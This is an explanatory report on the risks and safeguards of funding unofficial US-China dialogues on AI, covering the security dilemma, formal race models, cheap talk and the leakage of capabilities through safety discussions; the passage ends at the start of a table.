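# How Funding Unofficial Diplomacy on AI Could Backfire: The Risks, the Replies and the Safeguards

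## What unofficial AI diplomacy is and why it might do harm

In unofficial AI diplomacy, scientists, former officials and policy experts from rival countries, chiefly the United States and China, meet privately to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. Think tanks and universities run most of the meetings, philanthropists help to pay for them, and none of the participants can commit a government to anything. In September 2026, days before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, John Ruwitch reported in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that such talks were flourishing, even as the two governments traded accusations over stolen AI models and chip exports.

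Supporters hope the meetings will ease suspicions that could push both countries to build powerful AI carelessly. But the talks can also alarm a rival, and participants may reveal secrets, pass false information to their own government or be arrested. Donors who fund the dialogues have to ask whether they are making things worse.

### The tracks, and why the line between them blurs

Diplomats and scholars sort contacts between states by who takes part. *Track 1* is official negotiation between people with authority to speak for their governments. *Track 2*, a term the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined in 1981, is a meeting of non-officials from rival states who speak for themselves. *Track 1.5* meetings also include some serving officials, who attend in a private capacity. Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace writes in *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* that this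 format appeals to officials because they can leave their talking points behind and try out an idea without fear that anyone will publish it.

Funders often use "backchannel" to mean both Track 2 and Track 1.5 diplomacy. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and says it is one of the largest funders in this field, uses the word this way. Strictly, a backchannel is any discreet route for messages between governments outside their formal channels.

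The tracks are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper, because the non-officials talk to officials before and after they meet. According to Stanford FSI's *Scott Rozelle Joins Track Two Diplomacy Efforts on Scholarly Exchange*, delegations typically have their governments' approval, and officials often listen to them afterwards. Practitioners want ideas and information from a dialogue to reach people who can act on them, which they call *policy transfer*. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* advises donors against funding any dialogue that has no such link. Governments remain free to ignore whatever reaches them. R. David Edelman, a former US official who spent seven years in one AI dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that they enjoy "total deniability". A dialogue with no link to government could do little good, but most of the possible harm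 also comes through that link.

On the Chinese side, the state also has a say in who attends. Founders Pledge assumes that Chinese participants come only with the Communist Party's permission, and therefore finds the label "Track 1.5" of little use. Other accounts support this assumption. A Hoover Institution study found that Chinese think tanks and universities needed the central government to approve topics and foreign guests before hosting a dialogue, and that new rules generally limited scholars to one foreign trip a year. Some institutes require approval even for meetings with foreigners inside China, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'*. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, reviewed years of nuclear talks that his own organisation, the Pacific Forum, had helped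 to run with two Chinese think tanks that had ties to the army and the foreign ministry.

Beijing has since tightened its control over the people who know most about AI. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relayed Bloomberg's reporting that founders of well-known start-ups now face travel controls, as some leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek already did, and that the spouses and children of some executives also need approval to travel. These controls shrink the pool of Chinese engineers whom a convener can hope to invite, though they are not a blanket ban. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect Chinese participants' closeness to the state to limit what they can say and affect how others interpret it, but see no reason to exclude them because of it.

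### From the guest list to the debrief

A meeting in Thailand in May 2024 was fairly typical. For DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), Brandi Vincent interviewed two of the American participants before they left. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other was a former senior official who asked for anonymity.

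Choosing such people is the first job of the *convener*, the organisation that also sets the agenda and runs the dialogue. Guest and colleagues advise conveners to look for people who will respect the rules, think beyond official positions and have good connections to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence. The venue is usually in a third country, so that neither side hosts the other. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, and want room for meals and excursions as well as meetings. Informal time is useful because, as organisers and participants told Founders Pledge, Chinese guests often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more frankly on the side, sometimes at the bar.

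Before the Thailand trip, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices. The plan was to finish a set of proposed standards for testing military AI, including how a country should investigate an accident so that its rival could trust the result. In a role-play during the earlier rounds that led up to this, a fictional country's weapon killed a pilot from another country, and the players had to persuade the other side that an algorithm was to blame. They soon realized that nobody would believe this explanation. The former official thought this was a revelation to the Chinese participants, who had wanted to stick to broad principles.

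Guest and colleagues recommend that participants in safety dialogues follow the Chatham House rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it. After the last session, a careful convener holds a *debrief* (practitioners say "hotwash"), in which participants compare notes and judge which claims to believe. The next step is policy transfer, in which participants pass what they learned to officials. The Thailand team had scheduled a second round with the Pentagon, and the former official described how people with old colleagues in government "basically debrief over a beer". The Chinese side reports home as well. The same official assumed that somebody at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, and did not object, saying "We actually want to impart information."

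### The security dilemma

Someone might want to inform a rival's intelligence service because of the *security dilemma*, a spiral in which each side's defensive steps look threatening to the other and provoke a response. The example below adds some detail to a two-nation version for AI in Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*.

Countries A and B are both building powerful AI systems. Each is willing to spend a year testing a system before using it if the other does the same. Country A builds a large computing centre to check its models for dangerous flaws. B's analysts can see the building and its power lines, but they can't tell whether the machines inside are testing an old model or training a stronger one. They fear that B will fall behind if they are too trusting, so they assume the worst, and B cuts its testing to six months. A's analysts notice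 the hurry, conclude that B was racing all along, and advise their government to cut testing to three months. Neither country wanted a race, but both end up using systems they haven't tested properly.

Founders Pledge cites the "missile gap" of the 1950s as a real case. American experts believed that the Soviet Union had many intercontinental missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. A 1961 intelligence estimate showed that the Soviets had only four at the start of the sprint, compared with about forty American ones. AI could be harder to judge than missiles because satellites cannot count software. Safety work can also look like an attempt to get ahead, and sometimes it has that effect. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, can make the model safer but also makes it more useful.

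A dialogue can stop the spiral. A scientist from A can tell a scientist from B what the computing centre is for, and suggest how B might check. This works if B's fear is exaggerated. If A really is training a stronger model, an honest answer confirms the fear, and a dishonest one may persuade B to slow down alone. Founders Pledge accepts that dialogues can lower trust as well as raise it, and counts the discovery of a rival's bad intentions as useful knowledge. That knowledge may well be useful to a government, but a donor who funded the meeting in the hope of slowing the race could still regret it.

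These risks must be weighed against the benefits that lead donors to fund the dialogues. Better information might prevent the spiral. Experts can work through technical problems that officials lack the time or training to address, which Founders Pledge calls a "diplomatic subsidy". They can also help prepare for official talks. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that officials used Track 2 meetings to float ideas for restoring military contacts after these broke down in 2022. In a crisis, the same experts can pass on warnings. A former Pentagon policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020 China signalled through unofficial dialogues that it feared an American attack, and that American defence leaders then contacted their counterparts to say none was coming. This evidence is mostly insiders' recollections, and Founders Pledge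 says its report only partly validates its theories of how dialogues help.

### Who drew up the lists of risks

The two fullest accounts of what could go wrong, a report and a shorter article from Founders Pledge, come from people who favour dialogues. Christian Ruhl wrote the report, drawing on published research and on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers. Ruhl managed the charity's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which made grants for such meetings, before moving to another grantmaker in June 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl*. The report warns of intelligence collection, disinformation, influence operations and damage to official diplomacy. The article adds the risks that participants could be arrested and that the race could speed up. It also warns that dialogues might instead slow the race and so delay defensive technologies that make war less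 destructive.

The other list is in the report by Oliver Guest and Michael Aird, then of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and Fynn Heide, then of the Centre for the Governance of AI. IAPS published it on 31 October 2023. They based their advice on past meetings of scientists, such as the Cold War's Pugwash conferences, on handbooks on Track 2, and on their own knowledge of AI governance, but they conceded that they had "limited experience with safety dialogues in particular". They name three harms. Participants may come away more excited by AI's power than worried about it, a reaction Guest and his colleagues say they have repeatedly seen in others. Safety advocates may lose influence at home for having met the adversary. Technical insights may also spread ("capabilities diffusion").

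Heide had a stake in the subject. He helped to develop the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and later co-founded the organisation that hosts the series, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The two lists are also not independent. Ruhl thanks Guest for comments on the Founders Pledge report, and Founders Pledge has recommended donations to FAR.AI, which housed Heide's dialogues at the time. Agreement between the lists is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate opinions would be. People with a reason to play down a risk are believable when they admit to it, but their reassurances need closer scrutiny. Neither report quantifies any of the dangers.

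Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) reports that some officials see Track 2 enthusiasts as "meddlesome amateurs" who may lead the other side to think that a government is ready to change its position. In the United States, the political climate has turned against contact of any kind, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that advocates of exchange with China have been sidelined. Another objection is that a meeting may lend respectability to the rival government itself, though neither list includes this as a separate entry.

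In the table, the replies on capability leakage, a rival's standing and credibility at home follow Guest and colleagues. The rest follow Founders Pledge.

| Risk | The harm | First reply | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster race | News of a rival's progress leads a government to speed up | Governments already know what AI is worth, and uncertainty makes them plan for the worst | Formal models of races |
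| Capability leakage | Participants pass on know-how that helps others build more powerful systems | Researchers who want to share such insights can already publish them | Technical assessments of what safety topics give away |
| Unintended capability disclosure | Participants reveal how advanced their side's AI is, against their government's wishes | Conveners can put sensitive topics off limits | Technical assessments; testimony |
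| Standing for a rival | The meeting makes a hostile government look respectable | Rivals have often talked in order to reduce dangers they share | Experiments and surveys |
| Lost credibility at home | Colleagues and officials come to see participants as disloyal | Guests from third countries make the meeting look less like dealing with an enemy | Experiments and surveys; the careers of past participants |
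| Propaganda and infiltration | A state uses the dialogue to steer opinion abroad | Conveners can vet their funders and warn participants | Cold War archives |
| Undercutting official talks | Outsiders give a false idea of what a government would accept | Conveners can keep governments informed | Comparisons of official and unofficial talks |
| Spying and false claims | Participants collect secrets or plant exaggerations | Both sides expect reports home, and a debrief can catch falsehoods | Testimony and case reports |
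| Arrest | A government detains a participant on false charges | Conveners can meet in third countries | Case reports |
| Slower defences | Technologies that limit the damage of war arrive later | Competition is more likely to make wars worse | The long-run history of military technology |

The reply on leakage is that a dialogue adds little to a danger that exists anyway. The reply on arrest is a precaution, which helps only as long as everybody stays out of the rival's territory. The reply on spying is that it does happen but can be useful.

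### Why no single kind of evidence can settle the question

A formal model can show the conditions under which news of a rival's progress makes both sides more careful, but not whether those conditions hold in Washington and Beijing. An experiment can measure how ordinary people react to an invented meeting, though the reactions that matter most may be those of a few security officials. Archives contain what a government would never have told a researcher at the time, but they describe another rivalry, and Ruhl is unsure how far Soviet experience applies to China. Participants know what happened in the room, but their accounts may be biased because they chose to be there and many would like to be invited back.

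*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) brings together studies of unofficial dialogues for the United States Institute of Peace and offers practitioners a model of which form of dialogue might be useful in which circumstances. This guidance is for peacebuilders, who mostly want to know how to end a conflict. A donor worried about AI also needs to know whether a meeting taught a rival something, or hardened a threat assessment that will stay classified for decades.

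Nobody can observe what would have happened without a dialogue. Santoro asked whether the US-China nuclear talks had nudged the two governments towards official negotiations or had been mere "talk shops", and judged the question "most certainly unanswerable". He thought a narrower question, whether the talks favoured one side, could be answered, and he argued that they did not. The Americans shared more, but Washington had already published much of it, while the Chinese shared less on a subject about which Beijing published little. Santoro was judging dialogues he had organised, but others could check his claim by comparing notes of the meetings with the public record.

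Even with good evidence for each row of the table, the harms and benefits would be hard to add up, because one event can count as both. A counterintelligence officer would see the suspected intelligence collector at the Thailand talks as a threat, while the former official who talked to DefenseScoop saw the same person as a fast way to get messages to Beijing. Testimony might establish that the collector was there, but whether that did harm depends on what the report to Beijing contained and who read it.

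## Formal models of whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

A dialogue that donors fund to slow the AI race could speed it up. Suppose an American scientist mentions to Chinese guests over dinner that a US laboratory has made more progress than Beijing realises. The scientist reveals no designs, but the guests report the remark, and their government brings forward work it had planned for next year.

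Founders Pledge replies that both governments already know what AI is worth, and that in a race, "more information exchange is generally better than less". As in the security dilemma, a government that knows little about its rival prepares for the worst case, and information makes that case less frightening.

Theorists have built mathematical models that can test this general claim about races. It holds in some of the races they model and fails in others.

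### What a lead is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, a fixed number that measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then switches on its AI, which avoids disaster with a probability equal to the winner's safety level.

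Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. They value a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is their *enmity*, so a team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues show that when two teams know everything about each other, the leader will choose a safety level of D/e, capped at 1, where D is its lead in capability and e is enmity. If the leader's capability is 0.8 and the laggard's is 0.6, the lead is 0.2. With enmity at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

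If the leader chose a safety level above 0.4, the laggard would cut corners and win. At 0.5, for example, the leader's score would drop to 0.3, and the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth almost 0.3 to the laggard, while standing aside would be worth only 0.25 (a 50% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5). At 0.4, the laggard would gain nothing by cutting corners, because it would have to go below 0.2 to win, and standing aside would already be worth 0.2.

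If enmity falls to 0.2 and the lead stays the same, D/e is 1, so the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster. The laggard minds losing less, though it is no weaker than before.

Real teams rarely know this much, so the model has three versions. With *no information*, a team doesn't know even its own capability. With *private information*, it knows its own capability but not its rival's. With *public information*, every team knows both. The table shows the chance of disaster when two teams race, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Each team's capability lies between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill counts in the race relative to corner-cutting.

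| Maximum capability | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |

Two governments that have never talked are closest to the model's private-information case, and an honest dialogue moves them towards the public-information case. When the maximum is 1 and enmity is 0.5, that move cuts the risk from 56% to 42%. When the maximum is 2, the same move raises it from 19% to 23%. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other is therefore too strong. Armstrong and colleagues concede later in the paper that public information can be safer than private when enmity is low. Having no information is the safest of all, but dialogue can't bring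 that about because each government already knows what its own laboratories can do.

A dialogue can also change enmity, and less enmity makes every version of the race safer. In the lower half of the table, if a dialogue makes capabilities public and also lowers enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, the risk falls from 19% to 10%, even though the information alone would have raised it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also suggest secrecy for hostile races, but admit that it gets in the way of trust. On this model, a meeting is worrying if it shows participants how close the race is without reducing their enmity.

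The teams in this model weigh every possibility by its likelihood rather than planning for the worst case, but the formula gives a rough idea of what a mistake would do. A leader that is 0.2 ahead but wrongly fears that its rival has drawn level will take almost no precautions, and learning the truth would raise its safety level to 0.4. If the same leader wrongly believes it is 0.4 ahead, it will choose a safety level of 0.8, and learning the truth would cut that to 0.4. Founders Pledge is right about governments that overestimate their rivals, but governments that underestimate them would take fewer precautions if they learned the truth.

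### When a small lead decides the race

In the model above, the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that model but adds luck. The effect of luck depends on *decisiveness*, or m, which measures how much a small lead in score improves a state's chance of winning. For two states, the leader's chance is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)). With a lead of 0.2, that comes to 55% if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. Decisiveness is low when nobody is sure how to build the technology, and high when the technology is a better version of something that already exists.

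High decisiveness (m) usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to win it. It also affects whether disclosure makes the race safer. If two states learn that their capabilities are far apart, the one behind has little reason to gamble and the leader can be careful. If they learn that they are nearly level, they may cut their precautions sharply. Disclosure is safer on balance when m is low, because even close rivals then gain little by cutting corners. When m is high, races between close rivals can be dangerous enough to make secrecy safer. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the safer option changes from disclosure to secrecy at m = 6.

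Disclosure may still add only a little risk. As m grows without limit, their model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of about 49% for the settings in that plot, whether information is private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as their example of disclosure between close rivals. Before October 1957 each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but American officials underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch Eisenhower pushed the delayed Vanguard project forward, and the United States put up its first satellite within four months. Their example of secrecy is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990. They credit the secrecy with preventing a race. They chose both cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't count as a test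 of it.

Learning that you are far behind doesn't always make a race safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology, the laggard holds back if the rivals are only moderately hostile. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a wider gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous.

Nobody has measured m, the decisiveness of a race, for any real technology, and states act on what they believe it to be. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues thought that AI was at an early, uncertain stage, and cited a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass people at every job by 2060. They warned governments against believing hype. That advice is now out of date. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies were publicly backing a slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Officials who think the race is nearly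 over will probably also think that a small lead matters a great deal, and the model favours secrecy in that situation.

### Watching a rival slow down

Both models greatly simplify how governments compete. In both, capability is one fixed number, although a country can be ahead in software and behind in chips. Precautions in the models only slow a team down, although some real safety techniques also make a system more useful. The models also have disasters hurt everyone equally, and each state acts like a single person who knows how hostile the other side is and how decisive the race will be. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, and found that the risk goes up. The percentages are useful for comparing cases, but they aren't forecasts.

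The two assumptions in both models that matter most for dialogues are that everything a state learns about its rival is true, and that each state chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the other does. Real governments watch each other for years and can make their own restraint depend on what they see.

Newer models allow for this and are more favorable to openness. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe two companies that keep developing a technology until each decides to stop. The danger of a disaster that ends both businesses grows as the leader advances. Once the danger is high enough, each company wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they do stop. If there is a long delay, the first to stop may fall far behind before its rival notices, and one possible outcome is that both keep racing until disaster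 is certain.

In the next version of the model, each company suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. With little trust, both race to ruin however good the monitoring is. With a lot of trust, the danger that two sensible companies race forever becomes very small. With moderate trust, either outcome is possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a company that expects to learn quickly of its rival's stop is tempted to let the rival stop first. If both wait, neither stops. Stopping becomes safe again only when the companies would learn of each other's stops even faster.

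A second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets companies speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The companies race if the risk from getting ahead of that research is low, and the leader waits for it to catch up if the risk is high. At middling risk, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can also hide their newest systems for a while, as AI companies do, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

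These models distinguish two kinds of news that are both called "information exchange". Telling a rival how far you have got can make it rush, whereas showing it that you have slowed down allows it to slow down too. The second kind is harder for a dialogue to supply, because the rival needs to hear quickly if the slowdown ends, and a group of retired officials who meet twice a year is poorly placed to give that warning. They could, however, work out what a better warning system should look for.

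### Why a promise may carry no information

When a scientist at a dialogue announces that the laboratories back home are taking every precaution, game theorists would call it *cheap talk*, a statement the speaker can make without giving anything up. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States is being careful. A careful United States would want China to relax and slow down, and a reckless one would want that even more, because it could then win easily. Either would send someone to say "we are being careful", so China should still put the chance at 50% after hearing it.

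*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this to a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. It calls private diplomatic assurances "a canonical example of 'cheap talk'". Guest is not a critic of diplomacy, having also co-written the IAPS report on safety dialogues. A public promise is a little more credible, because a government that breaks it loses some reputation. In unofficial dialogues, the privacy that lets participants speak frankly also lets them mislead with little risk, and they can't commit their governments. Even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders change, and so do their aims once they have more power.

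Cheap talk can be credible when racing on alone is so dangerous that neither side would want to do it. Neither side then gains by lying about its willingness to stop, so stating that willingness can help them stop together. Patell and Guest also see some value in repeated contact, which gives each side noisy evidence of the other's priorities and a place to negotiate commitments that have consequences if broken. Founders Pledge adds that participants can learn from things nobody meant to tell them, such as whether a delegation respects its own safety scientist or ignores her. Analysts can also compare claims about large AI projects with what they know of the chip trade.

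The models show that the reply from Founders Pledge needs a condition, because information calms a worst-case planner only if the planner believes it. Such a planner is also the person least likely to believe good news from a rival. The later section on testimony covers what participants do about false claims.

### Two races run in ignorance

The missile gap is the favourite example of a race that better information would have prevented, but the Soviet Union wanted Americans to think they were behind. In October 1957 Premier Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that Washington would give up the race and yield to Soviet demands. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. American officials had plenty of information from Moscow, but it was false. Emery-Xu and colleagues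 think that the race might not have happened if the Soviets had shared their real capabilities in a way that others could trust.

Even that may be optimistic. The United States had only about forty missiles when the 1961 estimate corrected the mistake, and more than a thousand by 1965. Accurate information did not stop the race that the mistake had helped to start, perhaps because the programme had too much momentum by then, or because American planners had found other uses for the missiles. If such information can help at all, it has to come early.

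The Soviet biological weapons programme went wrong in the opposite way. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons and the United States signed the treaty banning them, Soviet leaders apparently took this for a trick. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before defecting, wrote that the Soviets saw continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick, a US army base, as a sign of a hidden weapons programme. Spies found no proof, but in Alibek's words "there could be no doubt that such work continued". The Soviets went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

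Founders Pledge suggests that more exchange between experts might have avoided this. But American and Soviet scientists were already meeting at the Pugwash conferences, which Founders Pledge says may have influenced the biological weapons treaty, and those contacts did not persuade the people who ran the Soviet programme. A visit to the laboratories might have done more than another conversation, though Alibek's account suggests that some officials would have explained away even an empty building. That account comes from a single defector, and people who have built terrible weapons have a reason to say they thought the enemy was doing the same.

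Both cases support Founders Pledge's view that ignorance is dangerous. They give much weaker support to the idea that dialogue would fix it, because in one case a government believed a false statement and in the other a government dismissed a true one.

### Advertising AI's power

A dialogue about AI's dangers is unavoidably also about its power. Someone who hears that a system could help disable a country's electricity grid may conclude that the country needs better safeguards, or that it needs the system. The IAPS report described in the previous section lists this as one of its three harms.

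Founders Pledge answers that governments have already noticed AI's importance, which is hard to dispute. President Xi has called for China to be in the front ranks of AI, and President Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A private meeting adds little to that awareness, but it could convince an official who thinks of AI as one important industry among several that the leading American scientists expect a decisive breakthrough within a couple of years. In the terms used by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that raises the official's estimate of m, even if nobody mentions what any laboratory has built. They suggest that a state may cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes a small lead will be decisive.

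Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a version of this problem for companies. A laboratory finds solid evidence that its AI can do something dangerous and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning helps others protect themselves, but a competitor can also infer from it that the laboratory is probably ahead, since advanced systems are more likely to produce such evidence. If the link between danger and progress is strong enough, the competitor will sometimes speed up even though it believes the warning completely. Rumours can have this effect outside the model, too. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of someone else's breakthrough.

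In a numerical example with invented values, the competitor speeds up after 61% of public warnings. When Ding also lets laboratories use a confidential channel, the figure drops to 8%. The confidential channel works by reaching the people who can fix the problem without reaching the competitor, so the result doesn't support private, unofficial dialogues, in which the competitor takes part. A warning given there has the same drawback as a public one, at least as far as that rival is concerned.

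In the model, if a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings make accidents less likely overall, even after counting the competitors that speed up. This is because a laboratory that expected a warning to do more harm than good would keep quiet. That result is no longer guaranteed if someone pays for warnings or rewards them with publicity, so donors should be careful about judging a dialogue by how many striking revelations it produces.

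Conveners can reduce the problem by choosing what to emphasise. A session on how to test a system before using it gives participants less reason to rush than one on what the system could do to an enemy. But conveners can't remove the problem entirely, because people rarely put effort into precautions against a danger they don't believe in, and evidence that a system is dangerous usually also shows that it is powerful.

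### Slower defences

Some people may have the opposite worry, that dialogues will slow the race and more people will die as a result. Military competition produces technology that limits the damage of war as well as technology that adds to it. A more accurate weapon may kill fewer bystanders, and a better defence may stop an attack. AI already has such uses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and set up a project to help defenders repair them. If the model had arrived a year later, the repairs would have come a year later too.

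Founders Pledge raises this objection against its own grants. It answers that, judging by long-term trends and expert opinion, competition is more likely to make future wars worse and increase the risk of accidents, so slowing both sides down is good on balance. The research behind this answer is less certain. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* finds that competition has sped up the development of powerful technologies and sometimes caused it, and that more intense competition will probably raise the risk of catastrophe in most of the ways it examines. But it also notes "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of these effects and, in some cases, about whether they are good or bad.

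So the answer is only a reasonable bet. The objection matters less to a donor than it might seem, because it applies only to dialogues that slow the race, and a dialogue with that much influence could also try to slow some technologies more than others. For instance, participants could agree on stricter tests for autonomous weapons without restricting software repair. But many tools serve both attack and defence, such as models that find software flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can fix.

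### Keeping military AI off the agenda

If news of a rival's strength can speed up a race, a cautious convener might leave military uses of AI out of the discussion. This rule would be easy to explain to a nervous government, and it would keep out some of the most alarming news.

It would also rule out some of the dialogues that donors most want to fund. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to a Brookings Institution dialogue in which American and Chinese security experts discuss the risks of military AI. The rule would also have prevented the Thailand talks on testing military AI. A security dilemma does the most damage when it involves military uses, and governments are unlikely to become less afraid of each other's weapons if the only experts in contact have promised not to mention them. Some military information would still get through, because a participant who describes progress in a general-purpose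 model also reveals something about what an army could do with it.

The race models suggest a narrower rule. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, disclosure does harm by showing two rivals that they are close together, and civilian research can show that as easily as military research. A convener could therefore let participants discuss how an army should investigate an accident or keep a person in charge of a weapon, but ask them not to compare how advanced their systems are. Both sides learned something about accidents from the role-play in the Thailand talks without having to reveal what their own weapons could do. However, the rule would also prevent participants from correcting an exaggerated fear of the other side's strength, which is what Founders Pledge most hopes dialogues will do.

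## Technical assessments of what a dialogue could leak

A dialogue can ban comparisons of how advanced each side's systems are, but participants can break that rule without noticing. They can also obey it and still give away something more useful to a rival, such as a training method.

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for IAPS, distinguishes capability leakage (revealing how to build powerful AI) from unintended capability disclosure (revealing how far a country has got). An engineer who explains a new training method over lunch has leaked a capability, whereas saying only that the laboratory's latest model finds software flaws faster than any human would be disclosure.

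Leakage could help a rival build weapons. It could also increase the number of developers able to build dangerous systems, one of whom may be careless. Disclosing a country's strengths or weaknesses also does harm. A government that learns its rival is strong in AI cyber defence can spend more on attack, and one that learns its rival's power grid depends on an easily fooled AI system knows where to strike. Guest and Williams consider these security problems a firmer reason for caution than the effect on racing, which a dialogue could either increase or reduce.

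### How secrets get out

Technical people can leak information because they enjoy discussing their work, and because it is hard to explain a safety method without describing the system it protects. Explaining how a company checks a model for misuse may reveal the model's internal design or training data. Details of how the company guards the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, could help someone steal them.

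A participant may disclose information deliberately, hoping that candour will build trust. Someone may also accidentally reveal it by mentioning which research a country is funding. The subtlest leaks come from discussing safety work, because laboratories tend to test for a danger when they have some reason to expect it.

To use invented numbers, suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 20% chance that an American laboratory's newest model could help design a virus. They also think there is a 90% chance that the laboratory would test for this if the model could help, and a 15% chance if it couldn't. At a dialogue, an American guest mentions that the tests have begun, meaning to show that the laboratory is responsible. The analysts should now raise their estimate from 20% to 60%, since 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.12) = 0.6, even though the guest said nothing about any results. The laboratory could prevent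 this by running the same tests on every model, because hearing about them would then give the analysts no reason to change their estimate.

Guest and Williams point out that such guesses may be wrong, and that other behaviour prompts them too. If a delegation keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons, or a company suddenly tightens its security, others may suspect that it has seen something alarming at home. Outsiders often can't see these changes, so a remark at a dialogue could be the only sign of them.

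### Safety techniques that make AI more useful

Some safety knowledge is valuable to a rival because it improves the product. A safety technique's *capabilities externality* is the extent to which it also makes AI more useful or powerful.

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers typically train a second model to predict how people will rate answers, then adjust the original model until its answers score well. If people prefer answers that refuse to help build a bomb, the model learns to refuse. But people also prefer answers that do what they asked, so the model gets better at following instructions, including those from soldiers or hackers.

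It can be hard to predict which research will have this effect. Guest and Williams note that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, seems to have contributed to methods that let models handle longer texts.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Most AI safety techniques are harder to share in this way because they are less easily separated from the system itself.

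Guest and Williams suggest three that might. Anomaly detection spots when a system is behaving strangely. Power aversion stops a system from seeking money or influence that nobody told it to seek, which if anything makes it less capable. Multi-agent safety prevents accidents that arise when AI systems interact. Simple trading algorithms interacted in this way in the 2010 "flash crash" of financial markets.

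The case for treating multi-agent safety as a harmless topic for dialogue has weakened since 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that worries about reliability and security are among the main barriers to using AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. A technique that stops teams of agents from interfering with one another would now help a company to sell them and an army to use them. Conveners therefore can't rely for long on a list of techniques judged harmless to discuss.

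A technique can also work as intended and still serve a purpose that a donor dislikes. For example, Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so better methods for filtering harmful requests could also make censorship more effective.

### Which topics are safe?

Guest and Williams went through the topics that a dialogue might cover and judged how likely each was to cause leakage or disclosure. The table gives examples.

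| Theme | Lower risk | Higher risk |
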